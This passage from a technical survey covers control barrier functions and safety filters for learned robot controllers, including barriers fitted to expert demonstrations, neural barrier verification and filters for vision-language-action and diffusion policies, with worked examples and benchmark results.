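Yin and colleagues tested three simulated systems, using two-layer networks with 10 or 16 activations per layer. On a scale model of a passenger aircraft, both trained networks had larger certified regions than the expert, a standard linear controller. Giving the ellipsoid more weight in the objective enlarged it further but made the imitation less accurate. On a model of a car's steering, a similar change increased the ellipsoid's volume by about 10%. The expert there was a predictive controller that took 0.38 seconds to simulate 500 steps, while the network imitating it took at most 0.012 seconds.

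The third system was an inverted pendulum with a permitted angle of up to 2.5 radians, or 143 degrees, from upright. The linear model treats the torque from gravity as proportional to the angle, but the true torque is proportional to the sine of the angle. At 2.5 radians the sine is 0.60, so the true torque is about a quarter of the model's. The method doesn't account for model error, so the certificate holds for the linear model but not for a real pendulum at such angles.

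The proof also requires the trained weights to match the certificate exactly, but training stopped after 16 to 20 rounds with reported mismatches between 0.08 and 0.17. Verifying the finished network requires fixing its weights and solving the original convex problem for P again.

Network size is a harder limit. The computation for the convex program grows with the cube of the number of variables, which grows roughly with the square of the number of activations. Going from 20 activations to 1,000 would multiply the computation by about 16 billion, so a network like MobileNetV2 is far too large for this method. Yin and colleagues also set all the constant terms in the network to zero to keep the resting point at the origin. With tanh activations, negating the state then always negates the policy's action, even if the expert doesn't behave that way.

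This method uses a Lyapunov condition rather than a barrier condition, although 1 − xᵀPx would qualify as a barrier function for the finished system. The Lyapunov condition requires V to fall at every step until the system comes to rest at one point. A barrier condition only limits how fast h can fall, so the system can keep moving forever, like the car on its oval track. The expert doesn't have to be safe, because the certificate depends only on the copy and the linear model.

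*On Imitation Learning of Linear Control Policies* (Havens and Hu, 2021) uses similar matrix inequalities for linear policies. Their method can require the policy to remain stable for every model error up to a chosen size, which Yin and colleagues' method can't.

Cosner and colleagues' method needs a valid barrier function before training starts. More recent work tries to learn the barrier from an expert's behaviour, as in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) and *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026).

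## Obtaining a valid barrier function

A function that is positive in acceptable states and negative in unacceptable ones is easy to write. For a robot among obstacles, it can be the distance to the nearest obstacle. To be a valid control barrier function, the function must also ensure that, at every state in the safe set, some action within the actuators' limits satisfies the barrier condition. Taylor, Cheng, Emam, Castañeda, Cosner and their colleagues all assume that such a function is given. If it is invalid, their theorems do not guarantee safety, however well their methods handle model error.

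A function that is more cautious than a valid barrier can still be invalid. For the car that can brake at up to 5 m/s², D − v²/10 is a valid barrier. At speeds up to 10 m/s, h = D − v is never larger than this barrier, so the car can still stop in time wherever h ≥ 0. But at 8 m/s and 8 m from the obstacle, h is zero and full braking gives ḣ = −8 + 5 = −3 m/s, so the car can't stay in the set where h ≥ 0. The quadratic program therefore has no solution, even though the car needs only 6.4 m to stop.

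### Fitting a barrier to expert demonstrations

Expert demonstrations show that safe actions exist. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) use these demonstrations to learn the barrier function h. Their method needs an exact control-affine model and pairs of states and expert actions recorded only in safe states.

They draw a ball of radius ε around every recorded state and call the union of these balls the data region. A computer then samples points in a thin layer around this region and labels them unsafe. Many of these points may be harmless, but the labels keep the learned safe set inside the region the data cover, and nobody has to record a crash. The algorithm looks for the smoothest function h that satisfies three constraints:

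- h(x_i) ≥ γ_safe at recorded states well inside the data region;
- h(x_i) ≤ −γ_unsafe at the samples in the surrounding layer;
- ∇h·(f(x_i) + g(x_i)u_i) + α(h(x_i)) ≥ γ_dyn at every recorded state x_i, with u_i the expert's action there.

The positive margins γ extend the constraints to the states between samples. Suppose h changes by at most L_h per unit of distance, and every point of the layer lies within ε̄ of a sample. Then h is negative throughout the layer if ε̄ < γ_unsafe/L_h. Similarly, h is at least zero around the inner recorded states if ε ≤ γ_safe/L_h. Let L_q be the Lipschitz constant of the left-hand side of the third constraint with the action held fixed. If ε ≤ γ_dyn/L_q, the expert's action at the nearest sample satisfies the barrier condition at every state between samples. If all these conditions hold, h is a valid control barrier function on the data region.

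The constraints can conflict because h can fall from one level to the other only over a distance of at least (γ_safe + γ_unsafe)/L_h. Robey and colleagues therefore drop the first constraint for recorded states closer than this to the layer, which shrinks the safe set.

The team checked the conditions in a simulated system with two state variables, both of which had to stay below 1. The expert moved in circles around the origin. With γ_safe = 0.1 and γ_unsafe = 0.3, h had to fall by 0.4 over the 0.167 units between the circles and the unsafe samples, which required a slope of at least 2.4. The sample spacing allowed a slope of up to about 6 near the safe samples and 9 near the unsafe ones. All the conditions held at every sample, but the team used the gradient at each sample as the Lipschitz constant, and the slope could be steeper nearby.

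The learned safe set was a ring with radii of about 0.23 and 0.40. It covered only a small part of the states that were actually safe, because demonstrations can only certify states the expert has visited. The method also labelled states in the hole of the ring as unsafe. Robey and colleagues show that this labelling isn't necessary, because a system in the hole must enter the ring before it can reach danger, and the filter can stop it there.

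Their larger test used two simulated aircraft with six state variables in total. One set of demonstrations came from a controller that already used a hand-derived barrier, and another from people steering both aircraft in a browser game. Networks trained on either set kept the aircraft apart in every plotted run, and farther apart than the hand-derived barrier did. The team did not check the density conditions, which would require far too many samples in six dimensions.

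The demonstrations should also include recoveries in which the expert moves away from danger, because the third constraint is easiest to satisfy there.

### Demonstrations with an imperfect model

Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, allow for errors in the model and in the state estimate. If Δ_F and Δ_G bound the errors in f and g, and Δ_X bounds the error in the estimated state, the third constraint becomes, for a single action component,

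∇h·(f̂ + ĝu_i) + α(h) − ‖∇h‖(Δ_F + Δ_G|u_i|) − (L₁ + L₂|u_i|)Δ_X ≥ γ_dyn.

The subtracted terms are worst-case margins. L₁ and L₂ must bound Lipschitz constants that depend on h, so the engineer has to guess L₁ and L₂ before training, check them afterwards, and retrain if they were too small.

They also replace the artificial unsafe samples with recorded ones. The algorithm finds the 200 nearest neighbours of every recorded state. States at the edge of the data appear in few other states' neighbour lists, so the algorithm relabels the states with the fewest appearances as unsafe. In their experiments, it relabels 40% of the data. If these edge states leave a gap, h can remain positive outside the data, where no constraint applies.

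Lindemann and colleagues tested their filter on lane keeping in CARLA, a driving simulator, with four state variables and a network with layers of 32 and 16 neurons. One run on a course that wasn't in the training data ended in a collision, although the filter received the exact state. They write that satisfying all the conditions may not be possible in practice, and their algorithm only requires them to hold "satisfactorily". The collision shows what can happen when the conditions hold only approximately, so it doesn't contradict the theorem. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* continues this line of work with a technique that infers the constraint an expert was following.

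### Training a network on the barrier condition

When h is a neural network with weights θ, the constraints become penalties in a training loss. Robey and colleagues minimise

‖θ‖² + λ_s·Σ max(0, γ_safe − h) + λ_u·Σ max(0, h + γ_unsafe) + λ_d·Σ max(0, γ_dyn − ḣ − α(h)),

where the sums run over the safe samples, the unsafe samples and the samples with actions, and the weights λ set their relative importance.

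The same loss works without an expert if the best available action replaces u_i. When component j of the action can range from −u_max,j to u_max,j, the highest possible ḣ is

L_f h + Σ_j |(L_g h)_j|·u_max,j,

so training needs no search over actions. But someone then has to decide which states to label safe. If the labels include a car at 10 m/s five metres from an obstacle, no valid barrier fits them, and training has to trade one violation against another. It is safer to label only the obvious cases and let the derivative term sort out the rest.

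Suppose the three sums reach zero. The constraints then hold at the samples, and nothing follows for the states between them. Take

h = D − v − 2·max(0, v − 7)

for the car, and sample the boundary h = 0 at 0, 5 and 10 m/s. Under full braking, ḣ is 5, 0 and 5 m/s, so the derivative penalty is zero if γ_dyn is zero. But at 6 m/s and 6 m from the obstacle, h is also zero and the best possible ḣ is −1 m/s. A random test with few samples could miss the gap between 5 and 7 m/s as well, and a network with thousands of weights can have many such gaps.

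Lipschitz constants can rule out gaps, as in Robey and colleagues' theorem, but computing a network's exact constant is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in all cases. The barrier condition also involves the gradient of h, and in 2020 and 2021 both teams knew of no general way to bound the gradient's Lipschitz constant except by sampling.

### The worst future value of h

A policy that keeps the machine safe can supply a barrier without any labels. Let h be a simple function such as distance, let the system follow a policy π from the state x, and define

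V(x) = the lowest value of h along the path, from now on.

This function is called the value function of the policy. The path includes the present state, so V(x) ≤ h(x), and V ≥ 0 implies that the machine is not in a failure state. V also can't fall while the system follows π, because the path from any later moment is part of the path from now and so can't have a lower minimum. The policy's own action therefore gives V̇ ≥ 0. Inside the set V ≥ 0, the barrier condition requires only V̇ ≥ −α(V), which is zero or less, so the policy's action always satisfies it. If π respects the actuator limits, there is always an action within those limits that satisfies the condition.

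The car's barrier D − v²/(2b) is the value function for full braking. A policy that brakes at only 2 m/s² also gives a valid barrier, but at 10 m/s it requires a distance of 25 m instead of 10 m. The best possible policy gives the maximal safe set, and computing its value function is the reachability problem.

The argument has two gaps. First, V can have kinks, where its gradient is undefined and the usual quadratic program doesn't apply. Second, outside the set, V̇ ≥ 0 is weaker than the barrier condition, which requires V to increase, so the filter may not return the system to the set once it has left.

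### Barriers that score an action

In discrete time the value function satisfies V(x) = min{h(x), V(x⁺)}, where x⁺ is the next state under the policy. Reinforcement learning can therefore estimate it from recorded transitions. He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, extend this to a score for each state and action together. With positive values as safe, it is

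Q(x, u) = min{h(x), V(x⁺)}, with x⁺ the state that u leads to.

An ordinary barrier filter needs a model to predict how an action changes h. A state-action barrier Q(x, u) already contains that prediction, so the filter only has to find an action u with Q(x, u) ≥ 0. Because Q is a neural network, finding that action requires a nonlinear search instead of a quadratic program. The network also has to cover combinations of state and action, which takes more data.

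For the best possible policy, V(x⁺) is the highest Q available in the next state, which gives an equation that reinforcement learning can try to solve:

Q(x, u) = min{h(x), max over u⁺ of Q(x⁺, u⁺)}.

The equation has many solutions. For example, if h is never below −5, then Q = −5 everywhere is a solution, but it classifies every state as unsafe. He et al. prove that any exact solution that is at least zero somewhere is a valid state-action barrier, and that the true value function is the largest solution. They add a loss term that pushes Q upward to favour a larger safe set.

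An approximate solution has no such guarantee, because errors don't fade from one update to the next. A discount factor γ below 1 makes the updates converge, but it changes the answer. One common version is

V(x) = (1 − γ)·h(x) + γ·min{h(x), V(x⁺)}.

Suppose h is 1 now and the system will inevitably violate the constraint by 0.1, so V(x⁺) = −0.1. With γ = 0.9, V(x) is 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01, so the state is classified as safe even though a violation is inevitable. With γ = 0.99, V(x) is about −0.09, and the state is correctly classified as unsafe. In a simulation by He and colleagues, the discounted and undiscounted versions gave similar safe sets.

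Learning from a safe expert instead gives a guarantee. A second network q scores states, and training enforces two conditions, Q(x, u) ≥ βq(x) for the expert's action and q(x⁺) ≥ Q(x, u) for every action, where x⁺ is the next state. If both hold up to an error of ε, the filter can accept actions with Q ≥ −ε(1 + β)/(1 − β), and the state then stays in the set q ≥ −2ε/(1 − β). In this set, the expert's action passes the filter because its Q is at least βq − ε, which is at least the filter's threshold. After any accepted action, the next state's q is at most ε below that threshold, so the state is still in the set. At β = 1 the bound is infinite, which is one reason the proof doesn't cover the reinforcement learning version.

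The simulated vehicle had four state variables and drove among four round obstacles. The expert steered towards a target while an artificial force pushed it away from obstacles. With β = 0.1, the measured ε was 0.083, so the safe set could grow by 0.18. The team had tightened the constraint by 0.2 to allow for this. The expert failed from some states where a collision was avoidable, so its safe set was smaller than the one from reinforcement learning. Collecting the training data involved constraint violations, which He and colleagues acknowledge may rule out training on a real machine.

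### Simulating a fallback

A filter can also compute the worst future value of h while the machine runs, by simulating a fixed fallback policy from the present state. A simulation can't run forever, so the method needs a base set, a small set in which the fallback is already known to keep the system safe. For the car, this could be all positions short of the obstacle at zero speed. With a horizon of T seconds, the backup barrier is

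h_B(x) = min{lowest h along the simulated path, h_base at time T}.

If h_B ≥ 0, the machine has an escape plan that stays safe along the way and ends where the machine can remain safe. As the machine carries out the plan, it has one at every later state, so the set h_B ≥ 0 can be made forward invariant. The filter lets the policy take any action that keeps such a plan available.

A longer horizon can certify more states. A car at 12 m/s needs 2.4 s to stop, so a two-second simulation can't certify it even on an empty road. But *Soft-Minimum and Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety with Actuation Constraints (2023)* gives a pendulum example in which extending the horizon stops enlarging the certified set, because the fallback passes through unsafe states. Using several fallbacks can also certify more states, since each state needs only one that works.

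The filter must also compute how the present action changes h_B, which requires computing how the end of the simulated path depends on its start. The direct method solves n + n² differential equations for n state variables. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Rabiee and Safari, 2023) reduces this to 2n by working backward along the path. For ten state variables, that is 20 equations instead of 110.

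The simulated path is checked only at separate moments, so the state could briefly become unsafe between checks. If the checks are T_s seconds apart, the state moves at no more than l_φ per second, and h changes by no more than l_s per unit of distance, then a margin of ½·T_s·l_φ·l_s is enough to account for this. With checks every 0.05 s, a top speed of 2 m/s and h measured as a distance, the margin is 5 cm. Smooth approximations that never overestimate safety replace the minimum and maximum, so that h_B has a gradient.

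All of this relies on the simulation being accurate, and a longer horizon gives model errors more time to add up.

### Training the fallback

Hand-designed fallbacks are often conservative. Rabiee and Safari's algorithm, RLBUS (reinforcement learning backup shield), trains a neural network as an additional fallback. Near each base set, this fallback switches smoothly from the network's action to the hand-designed controller's, so the certified part stays unchanged. Elsewhere, the network can output anything. If it performs badly, its simulated paths fail the check and the filter relies on the other fallbacks. The safe set therefore starts as the one given by the hand-designed fallbacks and grows wherever the network produces new escape plans. Training requires no safety violations.

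The network's reward is the backup barrier. At each state, the algorithm simulates every fallback, computes its barrier value, and assigns that value to every step of the simulated path. The filter already runs these simulations, so generating the training data requires almost no extra computation.

Rabiee and Safari tested RLBUS on a simulated pendulum with two base sets, one around the upright position and one around a tilt of 90 degrees. The task reward was highest at 46 degrees, a position that neither hand-designed fallback could certify at first. After 100 episodes, the learned set included this position. A second policy, trained on the task at the same time, collected more reward than a policy restricted to the two original fallbacks. Neither policy caused a violation, while the unfiltered learner caused several. The pendulum was an easy case because the motor could produce 1.5 times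 the maximum torque from gravity, enough to hold the pendulum at any angle.

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) apply the approach to a ten-dimensional system in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*. Their base set is a small ellipsoid around a resting point or a steady motion, certified for a linear controller using a Lyapunov function. They first train the fallback to maximize a value that is β^N, with β just below 1, if it reaches the base set safely after N steps, and zero if it fails. This teaches the fallback to arrive quickly, which matters because the filter simulates only up to a fixed horizon. They then freeze the fallback and train the task policy with the filter as its last layer, passing gradients through the quadratic program.

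The theorem guarantees safety for any task policy, trained or not, if the system starts in the certified set. It assumes a known deterministic model, a valid base set and a sufficiently fast controller. In practice, the filter checks the simulated path only at discrete times. The trained policy is at best optimal among the policies that this fallback can certify.

Both tests were simulations in which the ideal path left the safe set. A vehicle with three state variables had to stay within 1.8 m of the centre line while following a curve that swung 2.5 m to either side. A quadrotor had to fly a loop that rose to 3.5 m under a 3 m ceiling. The table gives typical tracking errors over ten training runs and the share of safe episodes among 10,000.

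| Method | Vehicle: sideways error | Safe | Quadrotor: position error | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned fallback | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% |
| Hand-designed fallback | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m | 100% |
| Explicit barrier, filter always on | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m | 100% |
| No filter, small penalty for violations | 0.53 m | 1.8% | 1.00 m | 47.3% |

The explicit barrier was a polynomial for the vehicle and a high-order barrier for the quadrotor. The high-order condition could use only the quadrotor's thrust, because rotation affects a higher derivative of altitude than thrust does. A simulated fallback can rotate the quadrotor first and then apply thrust.

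The learned fallback increased the share of task-relevant states from which the quadrotor could recover from 60% to 84%. Near the ceiling, the share rose from 36% to 69%. For the vehicle, the set of recoverable states could be compared with the maximal safe set from a reachability computation. With a longer horizon, the learned fallback covered 98% of the maximal safe set on the cross-section examined.

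On one graphics processor, training the fallback took 14 minutes for the vehicle and 40 minutes for the quadrotor, and training the task policy took 4.4 and 12.8 hours, respectively. Each decision then took 0.34 ms for the vehicle and 0.62 ms for the quadrotor. Adding two walls to the quadrotor task, which already had a ceiling, raised the number of constraints in the quadratic program from 110 to 312, but the decision time rose only to 0.82 ms. Removing the filter from the quadrotor policy after training left no episode safe. Adding the filter only after training kept every episode safe, but tracking was 41 to 45% worse.

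### Verifying a neural barrier

When a filter simulates a fallback, it checks each plan before relying on it, so no network has to be verified. A barrier stored in a network, however, needs a proof that covers every state. That proof applies to the verifier's model, so the verified condition must include a margin for any difference between the model and the real machine.

Exact methods exist for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z) for an input z. The verifier can divide the state space into regions in which each unit stays either on or off, so that within each region the network is linear and its gradient is constant. It then checks, region by region, that at every point where h = 0, some available action gives ḣ ≥ 0.

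The faulty car barrier above is a ReLU network with one unit and two regions. Below 7 m/s, the best possible ḣ is 5 − v, which is negative above 5 m/s, so the check finds the counterexample that the three samples missed. Now consider

h = D − v − max(0, v − 5).

The best ḣ is again 5 − v up to 5 m/s and 10 − v from there to 10 m/s, so it is never negative in either range. At exactly 5 m/s both gradients apply, and full braking satisfies the condition for both. This barrier is therefore valid for every speed up to 10 m/s, although at 10 m/s it requires 15 m when the car needs only 10 m to stop. More units would fit the true stopping distance more closely but create more regions to check.

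The number of regions limits the method. One layer of 64 ReLUs can divide a plane into up to 2,081 regions and a six-dimensional space into up to about 83 million. The verifier only has to check the regions that touch the boundary h = 0, but it has to find them first. If the dynamics are nonlinear, checking each region is also a nonlinear problem.

*Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) belongs to this line of work. Zhang, Gao and Qin (2024), in *SEEV*, speed up verification in two ways. Their training loss penalises barriers with many regions along the boundary, and their verifier tries a quick, pessimistic bound in each region before the exact calculation. They report much faster verification across several simulated systems and network structures. A pessimistic bound can prove that a region is safe, but if it fails, the barrier may still be valid. *Efficient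 Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) derives a necessary and sufficient condition for systems whose controller is already fixed, so a failed check shows that the certificate is invalid.

General-purpose solvers can handle other activation functions, such as tanh. The engineer uses a satisfiability solver to search for a state on the boundary at which every available action gives ḣ < 0. The solver either returns such a state or proves that none exists, but the search can become very slow as the network or the number of state variables grows. The counterexamples are useful for training, and Lindemann and colleagues cite several methods that alternate between fitting a function and searching for states where it fails, including the 2021 software tool FOSSIL.

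Sampling is the simplest check and usually the weakest. With a known Lipschitz constant, checking the condition on a dense enough grid amounts to a proof, as in Robey and colleagues' theorem. Random samples only bound the share of states that violate the condition. If 10,000 independent samples contain no violation, that share is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. However, the violating states may lie on the boundary, where the filtered system ends up whenever the policy keeps pushing it outward.

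He and colleagues use a statistical bound of this kind, Hoeffding's inequality, to conclude with high confidence that their conditions hold over the continuous sets. But they measured ε on the same samples they used to train the network, and many of these came from the same simulated runs. The usual form of the inequality requires independent samples that played no part in training, and even then it bounds an average, not the value at the worst state.

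## Filtering imitation policies that act from camera images

A barrier function takes the state as its input, but many robot policies of 2025 and 2026 turn camera images directly into motions without computing a state. They learn to do this from human demonstrations. A diffusion policy starts with random noise and removes it in small steps until the result resembles the demonstrated motions. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup in the bowl", and outputs the robot's next motions. Both usually produce an action chunk, a short sequence of actions, before they process a new image.

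Neither kind of policy has a safety guarantee. Cloning an expert with a known safety margin could provide one, but the people who recorded these demonstrations had no barrier function or known safety margin. The guarantee therefore has to come from a filter at run time, and the filter also has to rely on camera images to compute the barrier function's value, h.

### Where the filter can act

The most direct option is to filter each action just before the robot executes it. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built such a filter, AEGIS, in *VLSA* and describe it as the first to combine control barrier functions with a VLA. The VLA proposes a velocity for the robot's hand, and a CBF-QP finds the nearest velocity that satisfies the barrier condition. The nominal model is as simple as the wall robot's. It assumes the hand moves as commanded, which a lower-level controller has to ensure. Solving the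 QP takes 0.36 ms per step, about 2% of the control cycle.

A filter can also correct a whole chunk of actions at once. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) applies the discrete-time barrier condition to all the planned actions together, so the filter can start a detour early to help later actions satisfy the condition. A CBF-QP that considers one instant at a time can't plan ahead this way. In a test on a real robot, the corrected actions moved the hand around a bottle.

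The third place is inside the denoising steps, before the plan is finished. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDiffuser*, did this for a diffusion model that plans paths. Let x_k be the k-th point of the path. Each denoising step proposes a change to every point, and the method treats that change as the nominal action of the system

dx_k/ds = u_k,

where s is denoising time, not the robot's time. A quadratic program then finds the nearest changes that satisfy ∇h(x_k)·u_k ≥ −α(h(x_k)) at every point.

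The path starts as noise, so many of its points lie inside obstacles. The value of h is negative at those points, and the condition forces it to rise. For a linear α, the violation provably shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αs), so it approaches zero but doesn't have to reach it. In the maze experiments, finished paths still broke the constraints by a few ten-millionths. Xiao and colleagues suggest numerical error or the finite step size as the cause, but the exponential bound would allow a small remaining violation even without either. Requiring h to exceed a small positive number would remove it.

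A more practical problem is that a point can get trapped on the wrong side of an obstacle, because once it satisfies the constraint, no later denoising step can move it through the obstacle. Two variants of the method therefore relax the constraint at first and tighten it as the noise disappears.

SafeDiffuser increased the time for each denoising step in the maze from 0.007 s to 0.11 s, so a plan with 256 steps needed about 27 seconds instead of 2. Its guarantee covers only the points of the plan, so the path may cut a corner between two points. The guarantee also involves no model of the robot, so the robot may be unable to follow the path. *CoBL-Diffusion* (2024) added Lyapunov functions to the barriers in the denoising process. In *D-SafeMPC*, Sayar, Daş and colleagues (2026) address the missing model with a predictive controller that refines the path at every denoising step, and they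 tested it on a simulated and a real Franka arm.

### Corrections that lead into unfamiliar states

Suppose every demonstration moved the hand across the table at a height of 20 cm, and the filter lifts it to 40 cm to clear a bottle. The next image shows the scene from a height that appears in no demonstration, so the policy's output is unpredictable. Hu and colleagues saw this with AEGIS. The arm avoided the obstacle, rose higher than in most of the training data, and then sometimes failed to return to the task. This is the compounding error of behavioural cloning, except that the filter causes the first deviation.

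In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) measured how much a barrier filter can reduce task completion. They trained diffusion policies on three simulated tasks, with 200 demonstrations each, and then added a ball that moved across the table. In 100 runs per task, the policies succeeded 91% of the time without a filter and 4% of the time with a barrier filter.

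The PACS filter never changes the robot's path. It converts the policy's chunk of actions into a trajectory and only slows or stops the robot. At every step, it computes all the positions that the robot and the ball could reach, and it lets the robot continue only if the robot can still stop in time. The policy receives images and joint angles but no speeds, so its inputs remain familiar when the robot slows down. Task success was 69% when the robot had to be stationary before any contact, and 72% when gentle contact was allowed. A version that handled the actions one by one reached only 41 to 44%.

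*PC-Diffuser* (2026) applies the same idea to driving, with a barrier filter that keeps the planned steering angle and lets the quadratic program change only the acceleration. The drawback is that neither method can steer around an obstacle. A robot that may only brake will never get past a vase in its path, and a car that could have swerved may have no permitted action left.

Not all barrier filters cause a collapse like the one to 4%. AEGIS raised task success, because an unfiltered arm often knocks over an obstacle that then blocks the target. The filter prevents this kind of failure, but it can also lead the arm to avoid the hazard without finishing the task. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026) found that the share of such episodes rose from 1.5% to 21.9% with their filter. They propose giving the policy information about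 the filter's corrections, while Hu and colleagues propose adding training data from the states that the filter leads to.

### From an image to a value of h

AEGIS locates the obstacle once, at the start of an episode. A vision-language model identifies the most critical obstacle from the instruction and an image. A detector finds that object in the image, depth cameras supply points on its surface, and AEGIS fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses those points. A second ellipsoid encloses the robot's hand.

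Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, write the barrier between two such ellipsoids as

h = n·(c_R − c_O) − r_R(n) − r_O(n).

c_R and c_O are the centres of the hand and the obstacle, n is a unit vector, and r_R and r_O are the distances the ellipsoids extend from their centres along n. If the centres are 20 cm apart along n and the ellipsoids extend 8 cm and 5 cm, h is 7 cm, so a flat sheet would fit between them. The quadratic program can also turn n slightly at each step to find a direction with a larger gap.

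Whether an object is an obstacle depends on the task as well as the geometry. A cup is an obstacle when the robot is fetching a spoon, but not when it is fetching the cup. Park and colleagues found that one attention head in π0.5, a VLA that several of these studies use, concentrates on the object the robot is about to approach. (An attention head is a part of the network that weights some regions of the input more than others.) Their filter uses this head at every step to identify the target, and treats all other objects as obstacles. If no object clearly stands out, it treats every object as an obstacle. Tracking and filtering take 49 ms per step, just within the 50 ms that a control rate of 20 Hz allows.

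### Allowing for perception error

Each stage of this process adds error, so the filter evaluates h at an estimated state x̂ instead of the true state x. A cautious filter would look for an action that is safe for every state consistent with the image, but that condition is hard to check. Dean and colleagues replaced it in 2020 with a simpler one that implies it. If the estimate is never wrong by more than ε, the filter enforces

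L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂)u − ε·(c₁ + c₂‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂)).

The safe expert for imitation learning takes its a and b‖u‖ from these subtracted terms, with a = εc₁ and b = εc₂. The constant c₁ is the sum of the Lipschitz constants of L_f h and α(h), and c₂ is the Lipschitz constant of L_g h. If an action satisfying this condition always exists, h is a measurement-robust control barrier function, and the original safe set is forward invariant despite the error.

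Take the wall robot with α = 2 per second and a camera that measures the distance to within 5 cm. L_f h is zero and L_g h is always −1, so c₁ is 2 per second and c₂ is zero. The condition becomes

u ≤ 2ĥ − 0.05 × 2 = 2ĥ − 0.1,

where ĥ is the measured distance. At a measured 0.5 m, the speed limit drops from 1 m/s to 0.9 m/s. This is the limit that the ordinary condition would set at 0.45 m, the smallest distance consistent with the measurement. At a measured 10 cm, the limit is halved, from 0.2 m/s to 0.1 m/s, and at 5 cm the robot must stop.

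The term with c₂ matters if the effect of the action varies from place to place. Suppose changes in the wheels' grip make L_g h vary by up to 2 per metre. A 5 cm error then makes the effect of each command uncertain by 10%, which lowers the limit at 0.5 m further, to 0.9/1.1 = 0.82 m/s.

As with the safe expert, a stronger action is certain to help only while ε is below ‖L_g h‖/c₂. On the patchy floor, this limit is 1/2 = 0.5 m.

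To obtain a bound ε that holds in every state, Dean and colleagues use an error model of the form

error ≤ Lγ + σ/√N,

where N is the number of training images taken within a distance γ of the state, L describes how quickly the estimate loses accuracy with distance, and σ describes the noise in the training labels. With L = 1, γ = 2 cm and σ = 10 cm, an error below 5 cm requires at least 12 images near every state. The model holds with high probability for a class of simple regression methods but not for deep networks in general.

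In their test, a simulated Segway estimated its position and tilt from a virtual camera, using a regression trained on 800 images. An ordinary CBF-QP let it leave the safe set, while the robust filter, with an assumed error bound of ε = 0.2, kept it inside. The run supports the method but did not strictly meet the theorem's assumptions. The largest error in the robust run was 0.201, slightly above the bound, and the Lipschitz constants were calculated from differences between grid points, which can underestimate them.

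AEGIS and the filters by Park et al. and Agarwal et al. don't include such a margin. AEGIS's safety theorem assumes that the ellipsoids completely enclose the obstacle and the hand. Because AEGIS uses α = 10 per second, a margin for a 5 cm error would reduce the permitted approach speed by 0.5 m/s. It would also keep the hand 5 cm farther from the obstacle, which may stand right beside the target. An error of 5 cm is realistic, since Agarwal and Raghunathan measured a median error of 2 cm for the centre of a still hazard and an error of about 5 cm for a moving hazard tracked by camera.

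### Tests with VLA policies

Most of the evidence comes from SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark that Hu and colleagues created by adding obstacles to 16 household tasks for a robot arm. Each task has two obstacle placements, with 50 episodes per placement. The table shows results for π0.5 with and without a filter. Park and colleagues' figures are averages over the four task groups in an extended version with moving obstacles. Task success counts every completed task, even if the arm hit something on the way.

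| Test | Episodes per policy | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, filter | Success, no filter | Success, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, still obstacles | 1,600 | 82.9% | 31.1% | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Park and colleagues, moving obstacles | 800 | 76.3% | 26.9% | 69.4% | 69.1% |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan, six kinds of hazard motion | 3,744 | 65.6% | 27.3% | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan, real arm | 16 | 11 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

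The filters prevented more than half of the collisions with little or no loss of task success, but a quarter or more of the simulated episodes still ended with a collision. In their simulations, Agarwal and Raghunathan count a collision whenever a hazard moves by more than 1 mm, even if the arm never touched it. When only episodes with contact are counted, their filter reduced the rate from 53.9% to 13.2%. Their 16 episodes on a real arm suggest a benefit but are too few to estimate its size. Hu and colleagues also used a real arm, but they present the comparison in a video and give no counts.

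A filter must keep updating the hazard's position if the hazard moves. In Park and colleagues' test, collisions still occurred in 70.8% of episodes when the filter was given the obstacle's exact starting position but never updated it, nearly as often as with no filter.

Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception, and some to parts of the arm that the filter doesn't cover. Agarwal and Raghunathan's experiments suggest that perception explains only some of the collisions. With still obstacles and a filter that protected only the hand, the robot collided in 31.3% of episodes using camera-based geometry and in 21.9% using exact geometry. Protecting the wrist and forearm as well lowered the rate with exact geometry to 14.4%. With a hazard that moved 30 cm away, perfect knowledge of its shape and motion reduced collisions only from 22.4% to 18.4%.

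Other assumptions fail in their system. The elbow and upper arm have no barrier, and the links don't move quite as the filter predicts. If the quadratic program has no solution, the robot executes the unfiltered action, whereas Park and colleagues' robot stops. The barrier condition also ignores the hazard's speed, but this probably matters little. The hazards moved at 5 cm/s, so with α at 10 per second, the bound from the first section gives an overshoot of 0.05/10 m, or 5 mm. Agarwal and Raghunathan present the reduction in collisions as an empirical result, not a guarantee.

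English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, enforce constraints inside the VLA while it generates actions, much as SafeDiffuser does. On one of the benchmark's four groups of tasks, their method avoided collisions in 84% of episodes and completed 86% of the tasks, compared with 75% and 80% for AEGIS. But its episodes averaged 306 steps, while AEGIS had to finish within 300. The extra time may explain some of the difference in task success.

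### Hazards without a simple shape

A robot that lifts an open bag of sweets by the bottom will spill them. People can easily recognise a spill in an image, but no ellipsoid describes it. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) therefore computes safety in a learned representation of the image.

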